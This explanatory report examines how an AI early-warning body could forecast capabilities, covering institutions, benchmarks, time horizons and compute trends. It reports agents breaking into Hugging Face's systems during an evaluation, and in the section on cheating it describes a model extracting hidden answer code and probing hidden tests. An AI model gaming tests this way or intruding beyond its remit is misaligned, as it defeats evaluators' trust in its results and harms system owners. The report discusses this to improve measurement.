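# Forecasting AI capabilities three years ahead: what an early-warning body would need to predict

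## What an early-warning body for AI would have to predict

An early-warning body for artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing organisation that predicts when AI systems will reach a capability that calls for action, such as breaking into a power company's computers without human help. Governments have long run such bodies for hurricanes, epidemics and famine. They give people lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, in which to prepare. No single organisation does the whole job for AI. The United Nations, Britain and the United States each have one that does part of it, and researchers and former officials have proposed others.

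Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, almost all American or Chinese, make them. A benchmark is a standard test for models. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by mid-2026. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, often with little supervision. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer then cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it.

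Governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late to act on. The argument for early warning is based on this problem, which the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, calls an "evidence dilemma". Products spread fast (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and the people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it.

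Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, instead blames institutions for discounting warning signs because acting on them looks costly or alarmist. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she argued that there were such signs before the attacks of September 11, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. Her recent example is a swarm of OpenAI agents that, during an evaluation, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Her historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they are all disasters, and nobody keeps a matching list of ignored warnings after which nothing happened. Still, the two diagnoses call for different work, since somebody has to make predictions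 if the evidence comes too late, but has to assemble the evidence and get a decision-maker to listen if it is already there but scattered.

### Bodies that do part of the job

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the panel an early-warning system, but its mandate is narrower. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members serve three-year terms and synthesise existing research into one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The panel does not cover military AI. It can also produce short thematic briefs and update the Assembly up to twice a year. Its first report came out in July 2026. The next will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

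The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself. The UK government founded it in November 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances, which is closer to early warning than anything in the UN mandate. The government now words the mission more blandly on its *AI Security Institute* page, as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks.

At the end of November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that, on the current course, AI systems may gain new abilities faster than people find ways to supervise and control them. They called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,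 calls for global action*, 2026). On the same day he announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek an agreement among the G20 countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government acted on the conclusion he read out even though it gave no date or probability.

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre, then called CAISI, had agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before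 release. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which could affect how independent the centre's warnings would be.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with institutes like the British one. The mandates of the UN panel, the British institute and the American centre do not require anyone to state what AI will be able to do by a given date.

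### What others have proposed

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they do inflation and road traffic, and largely with their own staff. Governments would track benchmark results, research papers, the computing power behind large models and the spread of AI through each sector of the economy. Whittlestone and Clark hoped this would help answer, among other questions, which applications might be possible in two to five years. They thought the scheme was most likely to fail if a government paid for a measurement office that had no link to policymakers, so that its measurements did not inform any decisions.

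A 2024 US proposal instead begins with the discovery of a dangerous ability in a particular model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw tell the people who can repair it before they tell the public. The shorter version, the Federation of American Scientists memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, divides the work among finders (company staff, government testers and outside researchers), a coordinator who receives and sorts the reports, and defenders who can act on them. In the memo's example, a company notices during development that its model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems unaided. It tells the coordinator, an office in the Commerce Department, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the report,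 then arranges for operators of critical infrastructure to use the same model to find and patch their own weaknesses. The memo puts the cost at $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports. The plan relied on reporting duties in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so reviving it would require a new legal basis.

In August 2026, Easterly proposed a federal AI risks council that would meet every week. Technical leaders from the frontier companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including Chinese ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals is, and what to do now if it were true. A classified assessment would go to one White House official with the authority to order more testing or convene an emergency response. She thinks this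 needs no new agency or statute.

Of these, only the monitoring scheme is meant to forecast years ahead. The clearing house, which the memo calls a "fire alarm", would be useful, but both it and the council would start from something that had already happened.

### Five questions

A government that asks when AI will be able to do some dangerous or disruptive thing is asking several questions at once:

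1. When will the capability exist at all?
2. Who will have it?
3. How soon will it be cheap and widely available?
4. How much will people use it?
5. Will the pace of progress itself change?

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can answer the first question. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to scaling laws, the regular relation between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, as a sign that some progress is predictable. But the Federation of American Scientists memo stresses that capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or even after release. These views can both be right, because a model's general level may follow fairly smoothly from what goes into it, while the month in which it starts succeeding at a particular task is much harder to predict. A capability also exists inside a company before the public hears of it, so a product's launch date is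 a late estimate of when the capability arrived.

The answers to the second and third questions determine how long a secret or a restriction holds. On cyberattack skills, the AI Security Institute measured the best open-weight models at four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if the clearing house learned of a new hacking ability on the day it appeared in a closed model, defenders would have only roughly half a year before anybody could download a model with a similar ability. This short lead time is the strongest reason to want prediction as well as detection. However, people who can download a model may still be unable to afford to run it at scale, so whether a few governments or every criminal gang can use it that way depends on the running cost.

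The fourth question, about use, is separate from the others. The UN panel traces a chain from technology to access, then adoption (firms and people work AI into what they do), diffusion across sectors and countries, and finally economic outcomes. Delays can occur at any of these stages. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, yet its effects on work differ sharply from place to place. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but also Danish data showing effects near zero. The question of use matters less for sabotage, which needs only one user, than for a change in the labour market, which needs millions of users and employers who reorganise around them.

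The fifth question affects all the others. The directors of the British institute wrote in their letter that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". If that happens, every date in the first four answers becomes earlier, and trends fitted to previous years are no longer a reliable basis for forecasts.

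### Indicator, projection, forecast, scenario

People use these four words loosely, but an early-warning body would need to use them precisely. An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because changes in it help them predict what comes next. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

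A projection is the value the indicator will take if a stated trend holds. It is not a claim that the trend will hold. Suppose the best agents today can manage tasks that take a programmer one working day. After three years, they would manage tasks of 35 working days if that length doubled every seven months, or 512 working days (about two years of work) if it doubled every four months.

That requires a forecast, which gives the probability of a stated outcome by a stated date, such as "a 70% chance that by the end of 2029 an agent completes half of all software tasks that take a person one month" (the 70% is invented). The forecaster has to weigh the two projections, the chance that the trend breaks, and the chance that the test tasks make the agent look more capable than it is. A scenario is a connected story of what could follow, for instance a company that hands most of its programming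 to such agents and finds that it can no longer check their work. It has no probability attached and is used to show what one would have to prepare for.

By this standard, much official language about AI's future falls short of a forecast. The United Nations panel's projection that agents will "soon" do work that takes days or weeks if the trend continues has no date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, but it gave no probability. Easterly's council would write scenarios, with the evidence for and against each. All of these are useful, but only forecasts let people check afterwards, over many cases, whether the forecaster is reliable.

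### Why about three years

How far ahead the body needs to predict depends on how long the responses take. A few months' warning is enough for quick responses. A company can restrict access to a model in days, and Burnham needed no new law to set up a committee.

Building the capacity to test models takes longer. The British institute moved fast. It opened in November 2023, and a year later it and its American counterpart published a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UN panel published its first report about 21 months after the September 2024 agreement that called for the panel.

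Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force a little over three years later, in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages after that. ChatGPT appeared halfway through those three years, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that were missing from the first draft. A decent three-year forecast in 2021 would have helped them a great deal.

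So a one-year horizon is too short for legislation, but over a much longer one the projections in the example above diverge too far. After one year, the slow and fast doubling times give tasks of about three and eight working days, and a government could plan for either. After three years, the task lengths differ by a factor of about 14. That is a large gap, but the two projections still put the arrival of month-long tasks only about 13 months apart. After five years, the factor is 86. Three years is a compromise that is long enough for most of what governments do but short enough to keep the projections reasonably close.

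Replacing encryption takes longer than three years. When someone finds a weakness in the algorithms that protect banking and government traffic, every organisation has to find each place where it uses them and replace them there. In guidance published in March 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre gave British organisations until 2028 to take stock and plan their move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, until 2031 to make the most urgent replacements and until 2035 to finish. On that timetable, a three-year warning would leave time only for the stocktaking and planning. Governments have to begin work on that scale on much weaker evidence, or as a precaution without any forecast.

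## Measuring what AI systems can do

Researchers measure AI capabilities in three main ways. A benchmark gives the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon gives the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. An early-warning body forecasting three years ahead needs measures that will still work on the models of 2029, which most current measures will not do, at least in their present form.

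### Single benchmarks

A benchmark score is easy to understand, and anyone who can run the model and the test can check it. But a benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. Every model scores close to zero if the test is far too hard, and close to the maximum if it is far too easy. GPQA Diamond, the science test, was useful for about three years. Its questions each have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the best score in 2023 was not much higher. With top scores now at about 95%, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, because even a far better model could gain only about five points. Many tests saturate sooner. Most do so within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

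Faults in a test can also distort its scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The model writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024 and removed the faulty ones. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, as the research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. Since prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, it is impossible to tell whether a given result is too high or too low.

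Even a sound benchmark shows only which of two models is better, not by how much. Going from 90% to 95% may take more or less progress than going from 50% to 55%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is an attempt to get round saturation by putting many tests on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

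score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Many school examinations use similar statistics.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so scores were missing for about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method still works because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover.

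In an invented example where every slope is 1, an old model scores 73% on an easy test of difficulty 0. Since σ(1) is about 73%, the model's ability is 1. It scores 27% on a medium test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, at 2. A newer model scores 73% on the medium test, so its ability is 3, and 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. The easy and hard tests are now four units apart on the same scale, even though no model took both. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test.

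The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty does not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65. The public index uses the same method but rescales the results, so current models score around 160.

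A score like 2.65 is hard to interpret by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's time horizons. They found that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured two hours and 17 minutes.

The index is least reliable at the top of the scale, where an early-warning body would look. Almost every model scores close to zero on a new, hard benchmark, so it is difficult to tell from the scores how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

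It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which they admit is untrue. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on a test with images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The order of the current leaders also depends on the subject tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics tests alone, but on software tests alone it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone worried about AI that writes its own successors would want to watch the software score.

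### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a more intuitive unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It calculates a time horizon as follows:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.
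2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
3. Each model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
5. To find the margin of error, METR draws many random samples from its own tasks and attempts and fits the curve again to each one. The range that holds 95% of the answers is the interval.

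The curve in the fourth step has the same S-shape as the one in Epoch AI's index:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR chooses h and β for each model to make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, log h − log t is 0 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

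Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 95% at five minutes to 81% at one hour and 30% at 48 hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures that stood in METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

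| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
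| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR reported the last of these only as "at least 16 hours". The choice of success rate can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is certain.

The time horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, as a METR researcher explained in METR (2026). People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human labour is that of someone new to the job. The professionals METR pays know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. Success also varies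 among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

### How exact the horizons are

The intervals are wide mainly because the suite is small. METR (2026) found in a March note that the choice of tasks alone can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Excluding tasks whose text is public cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven. The model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

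Failures on short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon because of the shape of the curve. The formula makes success on very short tasks almost certain, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR's analyst replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine.

The human completion times are also imprecise. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of what METR's analyst takes to be the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend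 is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the trend's early speed came from this easy stretch, which matters when extending the trend into the future.

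### When the tasks run out

To find a model's limit, a tester needs tasks that the model fails. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This measure therefore saturates too, even though task length has no upper limit.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a bound. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This would be a poor position for an early-warning body, which would depend most on developers' own figures when those figures matter most.

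METR has since extended its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the suite to measure more capable systems, but METR has only estimates of how long people would need for them.

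### Models that cheat

A model cheats on a test when it gets a good score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the rules forbid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others it slipped code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

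The result then depends on how the tester counts these attempts. METR (2026) usually counts them as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR trusted none of these numbers and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

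Sol was an extreme case, but testers have to check results on long tasks generally. According to Metavert's account of METR's May 2026 risk report, METR reviewed runs that its software had marked as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate.

Cheating can also distort comparisons, because some models cheat more than others. Suppose one model honestly completes 50% of the tasks in a test, while another honestly completes 40% and cheats to pass another 20%. If the tester does not check for cheating, the second model scores 60% and seems better, although it honestly completed fewer tasks. Publishing each score twice, once with cheating counted as success and once as failure, would at least show how much cheating affects the scores.

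### Well-specified tasks and paid work

The tests so far mostly use tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. Companies can train models very effectively on such tasks because a computer can reward each correct answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to check, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are much weaker when the work needs strategic judgement. For one new task in METR's November update, models designed tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

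Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own office work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap by converting index scores into time horizons and comparing them with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's success on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is rough because it applies a conversion formula to models stronger than those METR can measure well, and because some of the tasks that staff give an AI may be impossible for anyone. Still, the known errors in METR's horizons are mostly around a factor of two, which is too small to explain most of a 33-fold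 gap.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, such as animations, building designs and small games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. By METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a month later, should succeed on about a third of 11-hour software tasks, so length is clearly not the only thing that makes work hard for AI.

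Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. A forecaster who took the 2.5% as proof that AI was years from doing paid work would have been badly wrong. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, but that is too sweeping on this evidence. Freelance projects are messy, but each ends in a product that a judge can compare with a finished example. Progress seems to have spread quickly to this kind of work and more slowly to work where nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like.

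### The OECD's scales of human ability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measures AI against human abilities. Its *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each has five levels described in words, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. Experts assign the levels after reviewing test results and published research. They placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

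These scales cover abilities that Epoch AI and METR hardly measure, such as handling objects, and a minister can understand them without knowing any statistics. But they are too coarse and too slow for early warning. They have only five levels, so AI can improve a great deal before a rating changes, and the experts need time to agree on the new one.

### Measures that can last until 2029

No fixed set of questions is likely to remain a useful test for three years. The Remote Labor Index is among the hardest tests in use, but if scores on it keep following an S-shaped curve at the pace of the past 13 months, they will reach about 95% by the end of 2027. Its method could stay useful much longer than its current projects, provided someone collects new and larger projects every year and pays people to judge the results.

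More funding would only partly solve the problem of measuring time horizons on long tasks. If agents can manage one-day tasks now, the doubling times in the previous section would take them to tasks of 35 to 512 working days in three years. METR could pay people to spend seven weeks on a task, but it could hardly pay enough of them to spend two years on one, and the models would have changed by the time they finished. It will probably still be possible to measure the horizon directly for tasks of up to several weeks. Beyond that, it will rest on estimates of how long people would take, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more even for short tasks.

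Epoch AI's index has the best chance of lasting, because its scale has no top and its method allows new tests to replace old ones. It needs a steady supply of harder tests, though, and each new test needs results from models that also took the earlier ones, which can be difficult to get. When METR moved to its larger suite, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A standing body could avoid this by running a few open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, on every new test.

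## Computing power, efficiency and investment

To build the AI systems of 2029, companies first have to order chips, put up buildings and secure electricity, and outsiders can see much of this years before the systems exist. They watch computing power, or compute, most closely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that trends in compute and investment have predictive value, because compute follows from the economics of hardware and investors lose money if they guess wrong. They also want independent researchers to test the forecasting models that use compute to estimate when future capabilities will arrive.

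### From money to a model

To train a new frontier model, a company, or a cloud provider that rents to it, orders chips and starts building a data centre to hold them. Construction takes longest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts it at about 2.1 years for a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, including about three months to install the servers.

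Training then takes weeks or months, and testing can take longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If construction takes 25 months, training three and testing seven, the whole process takes almost three years. Builders would have to start work in early 2027 on a data centre for a model due at the end of 2029.

Some companies build data centres much faster. Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would give the same computing power. According to its list of sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had no capacity in February 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. Developers can also rent computing power, as Anthropic does at SpaceX's Colossus 1, so a company with no large data centre of its own can still train a large model at short notice.

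### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N includes only those.

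Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes only about 2 × N operations per token because the parameters stay fixed. Training Llama 3.1 therefore took as many operations as generating 47 trillion tokens, three times the size of its training data. A company with many users can easily spend more on running a model than on training it. The same chips can usually do both, so the size of a data centre gives only an upper limit on how much training happens there.

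Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, through better training methods, model designs or data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a company uses five times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

Estimates of efficiency growth are much less precise than estimates of hardware growth. The blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall by as much as 60-fold a year. A reader replied that this was too high, but that a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of a given score seemed reasonable. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, since developers can learn from the leading model. The uncertainty compounds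 over three years. A three-fold annual gain would multiply effective compute by 27, and a ten-fold annual gain would multiply it by 1,000.

### Current levels and growth

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

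The world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. New sales show a change in pace earlier than the stock does. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the compute of the chips sold each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

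These are the growth rates and what they would amount to if they lasted three years:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× | 125× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| Total AI computing capacity | 7 months | 3.3× | 36× |
| Compute of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5× | 16× |
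| Compute per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.7 years | 1.5× | 3.3× |

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% efficiency it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, and in 100 days it could do 5 × 10²⁷ operations. If the largest training run followed the trend of five-fold annual growth from Grok 4, it would reach that size at the end of 2026, so the hardware for it already exists.

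Known building plans point to slower growth after that. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for early 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents due in January. Growing from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 14 months means doubling every ten or eleven months, compared with every seven months so far. Epoch AI may have missed some sites, and a fast builder could still start one now and finish in time. Most of the buildings for 2029 do not exist yet, so a forecaster has to rely on the trend or on companies' announcements.

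Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Huawei's Horinger data center is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity largely from satellite images. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

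Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so even a careful outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of about two. The 7% figure assumes that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's other figure of 1.5 million, Horinger's share is about 5%. The gap will probably widen, since Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

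Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is 1.8 times as much, and each dollar now buys about 1.5 times as much compute as a year earlier. Together, these increases imply 2.7-fold growth in the compute this spending could buy, close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, although some of the money goes on things other than chips.

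AI developers' own spending on computing is growing faster. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling.

### The falling cost of a given result

Once AI can achieve a result, the cost of achieving it falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

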